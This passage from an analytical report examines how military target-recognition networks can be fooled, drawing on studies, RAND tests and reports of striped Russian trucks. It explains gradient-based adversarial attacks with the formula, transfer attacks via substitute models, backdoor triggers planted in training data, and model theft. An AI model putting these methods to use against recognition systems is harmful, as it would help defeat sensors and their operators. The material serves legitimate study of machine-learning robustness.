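The recogniser's and operator's results have to be recorded separately because they lead to different conclusions. Suppose the opponent sets out three decoys for every tank. Per tank, the recogniser accepts an average of 0.8 tanks and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 decoys, so only 40% of its reports are real. After the operator's check, 144 of the 200 tank images (72%) and 30 of the 200 decoy images (15%) remain. The real share rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 3 × 0.15), or about 62%. The operator has removed most of the false reports but has also discarded a tenth of the real tanks the recogniser found. A record of the recogniser alone would overstate the decoys' success at producing false reports and leave out the lost tanks.

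The 400 images may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If the 200 decoy images were independent, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points at the 95% confidence level. But suppose the testers had photographed ten decoys 20 times each, and every image of the same decoy gave the same result. They would then have only ten independent results, and the margin would be about 30 points. The entry should therefore give the number of decoys as well as the number of images.

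Related research can justify a test but should not go in the entry's line for effects on this system. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra studied how physical changes to a vehicle's appearance affect a convolutional neural network, a common deep network for images. They used a smartphone to photograph 1/35-scale plastic models of an M2 Bradley and an M1064 mortar carrier. The changes degraded the network's performance. This is decent evidence that visible changes can cause errors, but the study did not measure decoys, and its vehicle size, camera and network all differ from those in the entry. It also has no bearing on whether an opponent would use such changes.

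Keeping the lines separate makes the entry easier to update. If analysts learn that the opponent has bought 500 decoys, they update the evidence that it can use them, but not the test result. If the developer retrains the recogniser, only the test result goes out of date. On ATLAS's single scale, an opponent's first use of decoys against a recogniser could raise the technique to "Realized" even if the recogniser rejected every decoy.

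The match between the tested decoys and the opponent's is the easiest line to forget, and it connects the other two kinds of evidence. An opponent may use decoys constantly and the recogniser may fail badly in the test, but the threat could still be small if the opponent's decoys are cold and the tested ones were heated. Measurements of a captured decoy, or thermal images of the opponent's decoys in the field, would show whether the two match, which more images of the testers' own decoys could not do.

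## Which weaknesses did deep networks add?

A deep network learns its features from training images through many layers of simple calculations, so nobody has to choose features or store templates by hand. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) write in *SAIPAS* that these networks now significantly outperform older methods of SAR recognition.

Deep networks also made a new kind of countermeasure practical. An opponent can calculate which change to a tank's image would most disrupt recognition, instead of covering the tank with whatever net is available. Most other weaknesses researchers have found in deep networks have counterparts in earlier recognition systems.

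### How a computed attack works

To train a network, developers use a number called the loss, L, which measures how wrong its answer is for each image. They calculate how the loss would change if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly, then adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels of an image and adjust them to increase the loss. The simplest version is

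x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

- x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.
- ∇L, the gradient, lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.
- The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, as +1 or −1.
- ε is the amount by which each pixel changes.

Suppose a recogniser multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "tank" if the total is above zero. The attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.1. If the attacker changes every input by that amount in the direction that lowers the total, each change lowers it by 0.001, and all 1,000 lower it by 1.0. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A tank that scored 0.5 would escape recognition in the first case but almost certainly not in the second.

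The advantage of aligned changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, if the weights stay the same size.

| Number of inputs | Change in total, aligned | Typical change in total, random | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 32 times |
| 7,744 (an image of 88 by 88 pixels) | 7.7 | 0.09 | 88 times |

A recogniser can therefore pass tests with random noise and still fail against a much smaller change that an attacker has calculated.

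Deep networks are not linear, but they may respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues credit this explanation of the weakness to Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the formula (*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, 2026). Other researchers attribute the weakness to the shape of the boundaries between classes, and the question is still open. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

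### Did older classifiers have the same weakness?

The example needs only a weighted sum, which the linear classifiers in Bhanu's 1986 survey also calculated. Template matching can also reduce to a weighted sum of the pixels, because the squared pixel values cancel when software compares an image's squared error against a tank template with its squared error against a truck template. With thousands of pixels, changes aligned with the weights could be very effective.

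Classifiers that used hand-chosen features had far fewer inputs than deep networks. With four features, as in one stage of the 1997 Lincoln Laboratory system, changes that all push the score in the same direction would move it only about twice as far as random ones. But each feature depends on many pixels, so an attacker might still be able to shift the features.

Hsain and colleagues tested this on features called histograms of oriented gradients, which count how many edges in each part of an image point in each direction. They calculated attacks on a deep network, then gave the altered images to four traditional classifiers and a small neural network that used these features. The classifiers' accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% in relative terms, where a drop from 40% to 20% accuracy counts as 50%. The one-step formula did more damage to the traditional classifiers than the many-step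 version, perhaps because the latter fitted the original network too closely.

Hsain and colleagues conclude that the weakness is a fundamental property of image classification systems, which is more than their experiment can show. They used small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and in preliminary tests the four traditional classifiers were right only 23% to 41% of the time. They also altered the same images they had trained the classifiers on, so some of the drop could come from classifiers that had memorised them and would have done worse on any new version.

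There is also a little evidence from radar. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier attack that fooled a support vector machine, a traditional classifier, 42% of the time on a two-class task.

Older recognisers probably shared the weakness, but their testers do not seem to have looked for it. It would also have been harder to exploit. Training a deep network requires gradients, which standard software calculates automatically. Some steps in older recognisers, such as keeping only the 50 brightest pixels, do not provide such a convenient gradient, so an attacker might have needed a lot of trial and error.

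### Attacks through a substitute model

In a transfer attack, an attacker who does not have the enemy's model uses a substitute model to compute the attack. This can work because models trained for the same task often rely on similar patterns.

In the linear example, suppose the substitute's weights have the correct sign for 600 of the 1,000 inputs. The other 400 changes push the wrong way and cancel 400 of the correct ones, so the total moves by 200 × 0.001, or 0.2. That is a fifth of the full effect, but about six times what random changes would typically achieve.

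In SAR experiments, too, attacks usually succeed much less often against networks they weren't designed for. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, images altered with three added reflections fooled the networks they were designed for 87.2% of the time on average, but the same images fooled other networks only 25.7% of the time.

Even that test made the attack easier, because the substitute and the target were trained on the same images. An army would not normally have its enemy's training data. But Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that it knows its own vehicles and could simulate radar images of them. When they trained the substitute on simulated images instead of real ones, the best average success rate against eleven target models fell from about 80% to 40%. They then narrowed the gap by adjusting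 the substitute, without using the target model or its data.

Armies have tested camouflage on their own sensors, as stand-ins for an enemy's, since long before deep networks. A substitute model extends this practice to the recognition software. Judging by the 40% figure, keeping a model secret gives useful but incomplete protection. But that figure comes from changing pixels directly, and an opponent normally can't access the images inside an enemy's computer.

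### Simulated attacks on SAR recognisers

An opponent attacking a SAR recogniser from outside has to change the vehicle, its surroundings or the radar signal. Researchers have tried to keep their computed attacks within this limit, but have tested them in simulation. They usually report a fooling rate, the share of previously correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

In a 2022 study, Peng and colleagues added simulated radar reflections to real MSTAR images. They had full knowledge of the eight networks they attacked, and fooled them on average 53.7% of the time with one reflection, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. But their method could place reflections in a vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would receive little or no radar energy.

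In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) kept all the added reflections on the vehicle, so the reflectors could move with it. They simulated attacks on nine classifiers, and their method did significantly better than the 2022 method when both had to keep the reflections on the vehicle.

In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) simulated changes to how strongly each part of a vehicle's surface reflects radar, so that the vehicle looked more like its background. This is signature management, except that an optimiser chose the changes. They call the results "real physics" adversarial examples, but produced the images in a radar simulator.

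Researchers designing these attacks usually assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption. They modelled how each reflector's brightness changes with the viewing angle, and looked for arrangements that would work from many directions. The table gives their simulated results against one network, AConvNet, which they assumed the attacker knew completely.

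| What the attacker knew about the radar's direction | Reflectors | Arrangement | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact direction | 1 | Computed | 99.2% |
| Direction to within 45° | 1 | Computed | 47.3% |
| Nothing | 3 | Computed | 40.7% |
| Nothing | 4 | Computed | 69.1% |
| Nothing | 4 | Random | 7.4% |
| Nothing | 8 | Computed | 82.2% |

The most useful comparison is between the two rows with four reflectors, because it separates the effect of computing the reflectors' positions from the effect of adding bright objects. In this simulation, the computed arrangement was about nine times as effective as the random one. However, soldiers trying to disguise a tank would not place reflectors at random, so the random arrangement is a weak version of a conventional countermeasure.

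The simulation also left out several things that could weaken the attack. Lemeire and colleagues did not model shadows, or echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull. They assumed exact placement of the reflectors and good knowledge of the radar. They also warn that some of the calculated positions might block a vehicle's moving parts or optics.

Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and they kept that statement in a 2026 revision. No later flight trial seems to have appeared. The Chinese review *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* ("Survey of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition") similarly describes the physical attacks in earlier work as only "pseudo-physical". Zhang, Qin and Wang designed an attack to resemble electronic jamming in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*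 (2026), but they claim only "strong potential for physical realization".

Fooling rates can also overstate the military effect. A T-72 tank reported as a T-62 counts as much as one reported as a bulldozer, although the first mistake might not save the tank. Classifier studies start with an image that already contains the vehicle, but in a complete system, a bright reflector could make the vehicle easier to detect.

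Designers can respond by adding attacked images to the training data. Peng and colleagues tried this with AConvNet, making the added images with either their own simulated reflections or a many-step pixel attack. The table shows the accuracy of each version of the network.

| Training | Ordinary images | Three added reflections | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
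| With added reflections | 97.4% | 46.3% | 13.4% |
| With pixel attacks | 96.5% | 10.9% | 86.5% |

Training the network on either attack made it much better at resisting that attack. But training with reflections made it much worse against the pixel attack, and training with pixel attacks barely helped against reflections. Designers of heat-seeking missiles faced a similar problem, because a seeker that rejected one generation of flares could still follow the next.

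### Networks that recognise the background

Researchers call it a shortcut when a network relies on something other than the vehicle, as in the story about tanks and sunshine.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for shortcuts by training and testing a network on MSTAR images with the vehicles removed, leaving only a frame of background 16 pixels wide. The network chose the correct vehicle type out of ten 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.1% with complete images and 98.5% with only the central square around the vehicle. The network therefore did not need the background for a high score, but a developer who saw only the 99.1% could not tell how much the network was using it.

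The shortcut arises partly because images of the same vehicle type have a similar contrast between vehicle and background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) measures how much each part of an image contributes to a network's answer, and links the shortcut to this contrast and to background texture.

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes, then tested them on more images from those scenes and on three cluttered scenes.

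| What the network received | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background became misleading in new scenes, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from ground close to the vehicle, because the "vehicle only" images were squares that usually included some of that ground. Even so, background shortcuts do not explain most of this failure.

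Training on more radar data did not remove the shortcut. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicles removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR using only the background, about six points higher than the other network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs.

SAR recognition had this weakness before deep networks. As Shaya notes, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using background shared between the training and test images. They warned against applying such results to real conditions.

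Bhanu warned more generally in 1986 about very limited test data, but he did not predict this particular failure. He complained that recognisers made too little use of context, and many cut the target out of its background before measuring it. Deep networks normally receive the whole image, so they can use context, including context that happens to match the right answer only in one collection of images.

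An opponent can exploit the shortcut without knowing anything about the network, by parking vehicles somewhere unlike the training scenes. The shortcut may also help computed attacks. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *SRAW-Attack* that relying too much on the background makes SAR networks easier to attack.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An opponent who can change the training data may be able to build a weakness into the network. The simplest method is to poison the data with false labels. If enough tanks are labelled "truck", the network will learn to misclassify tanks. Tests on correctly labelled images should reveal this, because accuracy will fall.

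A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images of tanks contain a particular mark and are labelled "truck". The network can learn to recognise unmarked tanks correctly but classify marked ones as trucks. Tests on unmarked images would not reveal the problem, and the opponent could put the mark on its tanks when it wanted them misidentified.

Some older designs would have limited the damage. If a template were the average of those 1,000 images, a mark in 20 of them would appear at 2% of its original strength. A system that stored individual examples could still learn the wrong label, but its engineers could inspect the examples. The 1997 Lincoln system had 720 templates. The networks in Peng and colleagues' 2022 study had between about 300,000 and 129 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can find a trigger just by reading them.

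An opponent may be able to poison the training data without breaking into any system. A recogniser for enemy vehicles has to learn from images of those vehicles, and the enemy controls how they look. An army could attach the same unusual object to its tanks whenever it expected satellites to photograph them, then remove it in wartime. If the network had learned to depend on the object, it might then miss the tanks. This tactic would also have worked against templates and human analysts, so the danger is not entirely new.

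Developers now often start with networks that someone else has trained, as Shaya did with both of his. They then need less data and time, but a hidden trigger could come from outside the organisation that builds the recogniser.

Published evidence on SAR seems to be scarce. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a hidden-trigger attack on SAR image classifiers, which it describes as invisible and adaptive. In practice, the trigger would also have to appear clearly enough in an enemy's radar image, which raises many of the same problems as placing reflectors. Poisoning can also affect classifiers that use hand-chosen features. Hsain and colleagues report that Mohammed and colleagues studied such classifiers for detecting orthopaedic disease and found them substantially vulnerable to a set of attacks that included false labels and model theft.

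### Model theft

Model theft means copying a model without permission, either by taking the file or by studying the model's outputs. A linear model with 1,000 weights and one constant has 1,001 unknown numbers, and an attacker who can see exact scores can calculate them all from 1,001 suitable inputs. A deep network's weights cannot be calculated so simply, but an attacker can record the network's outputs for many images and train a copy to produce the same outputs. The attacker can then use the copy as the substitute in a transfer attack.

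This method works best on an online service that anyone can query, but an army would not normally let an enemy submit images to its recogniser. The enemy is more likely to get the model by capturing a drone or missile that carries it, or through a spy or a cyberattack.

Armed forces knew the danger of an opponent obtaining their systems long before deep learning, as the US Air Force's flare trials with a Soviet Atoll seeker show. An opponent who stole a template library would also have seen which configurations were missing. An attacker who steals a network gains more, because they can calculate gradients from it and design a change for a particular vehicle. In the simulations, this was the difference between 87.2% and 25.7%.

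Stealing a network would be less useful if the owner later retrained it, but attacks that worked on the old version might still partly work on the new one, because attacks can transfer between networks.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar vehicles

Most classifier networks turn their scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a score s₁ among several scores, the usual formula is

p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + …)

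Only the differences between the scores affect the result. In this invented example, the network's training data included no vehicles of the second vehicle's type.

| What was there | Tank score | Personnel carrier score | Howitzer score | Reported chance of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| Unknown vehicle | −6 | −9 | −10 | 94% |

All three scores for the unknown vehicle are very low, so the vehicle may not look much like anything in the training data. But "tank" is still three points ahead of the next choice, and the formula gives the same 94%. An operator who saw only the percentage would have no reason to doubt it.

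A template classifier had some protection against unfamiliar objects because it could report "unknown", but the 1997 Lincoln system still mistook most HMMWVs for M113 personnel carriers at 1-metre resolution. Designers can add a rejection rule to a deep network, but as with template classifiers, a stricter rule rejects more real targets along with more unfamiliar objects.

In Peng and colleagues' 2022 study, when simulated reflections fooled AConvNet, its average confidence in the wrong label was 86.5% to 91%. These figures are high partly because the attack could keep changing the reflections until the network's confidence in the correct label fell below 10%, leaving at least 90% for the wrong labels.

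Unfamiliar viewing angles also cause errors. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken with the radar pointed down at certain angles, then tested them at others. Their average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The standard MSTAR test has a gap of only 2 degrees, although MSTAR's extended operating conditions already included new viewing angles.

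Less obviously, a gap in the training data did more harm when only a few vehicle types had it. When no type had training images at the test angle, and the nearest were 45 degrees away, Shaya's networks were right 22.4% of the time. When most types had images at that angle, the networks recognised the few that didn't only 9.0% of the time, and assigned most of their images to the types with more complete data. The networks had perhaps learned to associate the angle with those types.

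Adding training images of the vehicles that are easiest to photograph can worsen recognition of the others, even as the overall score improves. An opponent would benefit most from this when using rare vehicles that it had kept out of sight.

### New, enlarged or already known

In the table, "enlarged" means a similar weakness already existed, but deep networks made it more serious or easier to exploit. The evidence column covers only SAR recognisers.

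| Weakness | Older counterpart | Verdict | Evidence on SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attacks | Linear and template classifiers probably shared the weakness, apparently untested | New | Good in simulation, none from flight trials |
| Transfer from a substitute model | Testing countermeasures on one's own sensors | Enlarged | Digital and simulated tests, with much lower success |
| Background shortcuts | Older methods that used the background in MSTAR | Already known | Strong, from real radar images |
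| Errors in new scenes or at new angles | Extended operating conditions | Already known | Strong, from real radar images |
| Poisoned training data | Misleading reference data | Enlarged | Weak |
| Hidden triggers | No close counterpart | New | Weak |
| Model theft | Captured seekers | Enlarged | Weak for theft itself; simulations show the value of having the model |
| Confident errors on unfamiliar vehicles | HMMWVs reported as M113s | Enlarged | Good for the errors, weaker for the confidence |

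## Do conventional or computed countermeasures threaten deployed systems more?

Conventional countermeasures are probably the larger threat to deployed recognisers today, mainly because opponents already use them and can do so without knowing anything about the software. There is much less evidence on how well either kind works against a modern recogniser. The most direct comparison is a study that RAND, a US research organisation, finished in August 2021. Newer evidence from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces have put tyres on aircraft and stripes on trucks, consists almost entirely of photographs and opinions.

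### How much an attacker needs to know

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues) describes a hypothetical search by US forces for a valuable enemy asset, using cameras, SAR and intercepted communications. Software sorts the data, and people review what it reports. The enemy wants to stay hidden, so the study covers only missed targets.

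In the RAND study's first test, a small network learned to classify tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and ships, with 73% accuracy. The researchers then attacked it with the one-step gradient formula, using either the network itself or a substitute.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 8% | 65 |
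| Its training data and design | 10% | 63 |
| Its training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Its design only | 15% | 58 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

In RAND's test, an attacker who had neither the data nor the network's design did only 10 points worse than one who had the network itself. If this held for military recognisers, secrecy would offer almost no defence. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that any substitute network trained on them closely resembles the target. In SAR simulations, attacks succeeded about half as often when the substitute had learned from simulated images instead of the real training data. RAND's attacker could also change every pixel directly, and the study doesn't report how well random changes of the same size worked.

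RAND's researchers tried two defences, and both had serious drawbacks. The first split the training data among three networks so that the owner could replace a stolen one. Each network scored only 10–12% against the attacker with the least knowledge, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. The second shuffled the pixels before classification, which made attacks much less effective but also cut ordinary accuracy by 20%.

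### Printed patches on a Jeep

For the next test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of three detectors, calculated patterns to disrupt them, and printed the patterns as patches. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero for all three detectors.

The printed patches had much less effect. The detectors located the unpatched Jeep in most frames, although one often called it a building. When patches were added, the detectors sometimes reported the Jeep as two objects, but only when the drone was low. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the patterns clearly and the patches stopped working. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches and no comparison with a plain or randomly coloured sheet, so even the low-altitude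 result doesn't show that calculating the pattern made a difference.

The 100-foot limit applies to one camera and one size of patch. For example, a camera might record 10 pixels per foot from a height of 100 feet. A 12-foot Jeep would then be 120 pixels long, and a 4-foot patch on it would be 40 pixels long. At 400 feet, they would shrink to 30 and 10 pixels. If the detector needs 30 pixels to find a Jeep and the patch needs 40 to disrupt the detector, the patch works only up to 100 feet, while the detector works up to 400. A lens four times as powerful would raise both limits fourfold, so the patch would still fail over most of the detector's range.

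The RAND study concludes that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft might take patches at least as large as football fields. This estimate seems to assume that the camera stays the same as the distance grows. An aircraft that has to recognise a Jeep from far away would carry a more powerful lens, which would also show a smaller patch more clearly. The patch would still have to work at angles and distances that its owner cannot control.

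### Radar reflectors and altered speech

RAND's SAR test simulated a conventional countermeasure. The researchers trained a detector to find and name vehicles in MSTAR in Context, an existing dataset that places MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if the detector locates and names the vehicles correctly.

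| Simulated scene | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed randomly in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector in the middle of each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector in the middle of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining removed almost the whole effect, a more complete recovery than Peng and colleagues got by training a network on added reflections. This is possibly because their attack could try different positions for the reflections until one worked, while RAND's reflectors were always in the middle. Both results are simulated. Zhang and colleagues also warn that reflectors make an area conspicuous, which could prompt the searcher to send an aircraft with a camera.

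The study's only numerical comparison of conventional and computed changes uses speech. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in different ways and tested whether a network could identify the speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

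Lowering the sampling rate (recording the sound at fewer moments per second) did four times as much damage as the computed attack, and people could not hear the difference. But the researchers had computed the attack against software that transcribes speech, where it could succeed every time, and then tested it on software that identifies speakers. The 70% therefore measures how well an attack works on a system it was not designed for, and an attack designed for speaker identification might have done much better.

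The computed attack was also the hardest to notice. A simple statistical plot clearly separated the other three changes from normal recordings, but not this one. But the attack was fragile. When the researchers sent recordings by radio, static ruined the transcription of even the unaltered ones, so an attacker would have little reason to compute an attack.

### How far RAND's conclusion holds

Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that older methods are cheaper, more practical and often more effective. The Jeep test supports the claim about risk fairly well, since the patches failed in the real world even when designed with complete knowledge of the detectors. The claim that older methods are often more effective depends largely on the speech test, which was unfair to the computed attack.

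The study also left out decoys, because time and resources were limited and its sponsor, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, preferred to exclude them. This probably makes the conventional threat look smaller than it is, as decoys were the most effective technique in the US joint test of 1995. The study also omitted computed patterns that make a recogniser report objects that are not there, so it does not show which kind of countermeasure would cause more false alarms.

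Another of its arguments is weaker than it looks because it assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If a patch fools a recogniser in 99% of video frames, then at 30 frames per second the recogniser would still be right once every 3.3 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues say is enough to track a vehicle. They note the assumption, but consecutive frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light, so an error in one frame will probably recur in the next.

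| How long each result lasts | Average wait for a correct identification |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes |

If a patch fooled the detector 99% of the time and each result lasted 10 seconds, a drone that watched the vehicle for two minutes would have only an 11% chance of identifying it at all. A single correct frame might not help much either, because the software would have to distinguish it from the false alarms that clutter causes in single frames. Correcting the arithmetic therefore removes one argument against patches, but the printed patches never came close to fooling the detectors 99% of the time at every height.

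A stronger argument is that systems can use several kinds of sensor, and a printed patch does not affect radar. The RAND study still warns against simply combining the sensors' outputs by vote. Its example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. A countermeasure that only makes a recogniser switch between classifications could disrupt a badly designed tracker in a similar way.

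### Tyres on Russian aircraft

Photographs from 2023 showed valuable Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings, but did not establish why they were there. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes visual tricks on Russia's most important aircraft as a way to confuse long-range weapons that use image matching. If a weapon compares its sensor image with a stored picture, rows of tyres would change much of the aircraft's appearance from above, as turning the turret changes a tank's.

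The best-informed public opinion on the tyres' effect comes from Schuyler Moore, who was chief technology officer of US Central Command when she discussed them in 2024. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, she said "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark suggests that someone had tried the tyres on real models, but it doesn't show which models, how often they failed or whether any weapon missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

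### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The first photographs of a striped Russian truck appeared at the end of May 2026. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian analysis site Defense Express described one on 30 May, and Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) shows an image that a Russian blogger posted a day later. In his caption, he called the stripes an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. Pictures soon showed two makes of truck with at least two patterns, one of straight stripes and one of swirls.

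These photographs are good evidence that some Russian units painted stripes on trucks, and the caption is fair evidence of why. They don't show how many trucks had stripes or how long units kept using them. Haber Vitrini's *Rus kamyonları neden 'zebra' kamuflajıyla kaplı* (2026) still described the stripes in late November, but its headline is nearly the same as the Modern Ghana article's, so it may repeat older news.

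The stripes are a conventional countermeasure unless someone computed them to fool a recognition model, and none of the reports suggests that anyone did. An Economist article that Infobae republished in Spanish discusses them alongside adversarial examples because both hide expected features behind unexpected ones, but unusual paint can do that without any computation.

Experts disagree about whether dazzle stripes work against machine vision. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images a classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* reports the opposing view of Defense Express, which said that dazzle was meant to disrupt naval rangefinders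 and makes no sense against machine vision because it works differently.

Two Russian military bloggers quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* also had doubts. One thought the stripes were a dubious way to confuse automatic tracking, and the other joked that they would help only among a herd of zebras.

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate searching from tracking. During a search, software compares each truck with what it learned in training, so unfamiliar paint may prevent it from recognizing the truck. Once an operator has selected the truck, a tracker of the kind the first blogger described looks for the same patch of image in the next frame. It can do this without recognizing the patch as a truck, and bold stripes probably make the patch easier to follow. Defense Express is right that the stripes can't work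 as they did on ships, but they might still affect a classifier in a different way.

None of these reports gives a measured effect. The closest thing to data is a count by Tochnyi, an open-source analysis group. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, relaying the Telegraph, says the group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. To estimate the effect of stripes, an analyst would also need to know what share of the trucks on the road had them. Figures for dazzle ships in the First World War had a similar gap.

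Even if we knew what share of trucks had stripes, 130 strikes would be a small sample. If 10% of trucks had stripes and the paint did nothing, we would expect 13 strikes on striped trucks, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 20. If the paint halved the risk, we would expect about 7, which is within that range.

Other precautions would confuse the comparison further. 24tv.ua's *Стало еще смешнее* cites a Ukrainian monitoring channel that said Russian crews also had orders to use non-military colours and civilian emblems, watch the sky, and drive mainly in bad weather and on side roads. A unit that paints its trucks may also follow the other orders more carefully, and protection that came from driving in bad weather would then be wrongly attributed to the paint.

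### People and thermal cameras

Stripes make a truck much easier for a person to see, and people still take part in most drone strikes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against trucks, reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then attacks it without further control.

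If the software flags a share f of trucks and the operator notices a share h of those it misses, together they find f + (1 − f) × h of the trucks. The percentages below are invented.

| Truck | Flagged by software | Noticed by operator if not flagged | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with an operator | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Striped, with an operator | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Striped, with a very attentive operator | 40% | 70% | 82% |
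| Plain, no operator | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Striped, no operator | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The stripes halve the number of trucks the software finds, but they give no benefit against an operator attentive enough to spot the ones it misses. An operator who supervises several drones at once will notice fewer of the trucks that the software hasn't flagged, so the paint would become more useful as drones take over more of the search. 24sata's *RATNE ZEBRE Ovako se Rusi brane od ukrajinskih dronova*, a Croatian summary of TWZ's analysis, also suggests that the paint is probably meant for autonomous search.

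The paint matters less against thermal cameras. *Zebrasta kamuflaža*, a report by the Slovenian site 24ur.com, says the stripes may have no effect, because a thermal camera detects a truck's heat whatever its colour. Defense Express adds that an operator with such a camera may not notice them. In thermal images, the stripes would neither hide the truck from software nor make it stand out to a person. A cover that reduced the truck's heat signature could make it harder for both software and people to find.

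### The retraining cycle

If stripes do reduce recognition, the drones' developers can add images of striped trucks to the training data. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, and that the opponent could then change the paint and start the cycle again. RAND's researchers estimated that developing a response to an attack on AI takes days to weeks and that installing new software takes hours. The attack could go unnoticed for any length of time, because a recogniser gives no warning when it misses a truck.

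Striped trucks were easy to notice because people posted pictures of them online. Developers may not need thousands of real photographs to retrain a detector to recognize them. RAND's researchers retrained their SAR detector with simulated reflectors, and developers could similarly add stripes digitally to existing pictures of trucks. Nobody seems to have published how well this works for the trucks in Ukraine.

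The advantage then depends on timing. If retraining takes three weeks and the army repaints its trucks every twelve weeks, each new pattern protects them for only a quarter of the time. To stay protected continuously, the army would have to repaint every truck every three weeks, each time in a pattern new to the software. The developers would need only one update for the whole drone fleet. Over many rounds, paint is a poor investment unless retraining is slow or repainting is very cheap.

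Training on many strange patterns at once could end the cycle sooner, but De Cubber warns that software that learns to recognise military buses must not label school buses as military too. On roads that soldiers share with civilians, a recogniser that accepts trucks in any colour might mark more civilian trucks as military.

It is unclear whether Russia has begun changing its patterns in response to retraining. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may be one such change. But TWZ reported both patterns within days of the first photographs, probably too soon for anyone to have learned that the stripes had stopped working. Two units with different ideas about camouflage would explain the two patterns just as well. Brave1 says that both sides keep adapting and that Ukraine adapts faster, but it has given no details and has an obvious interest in saying so.

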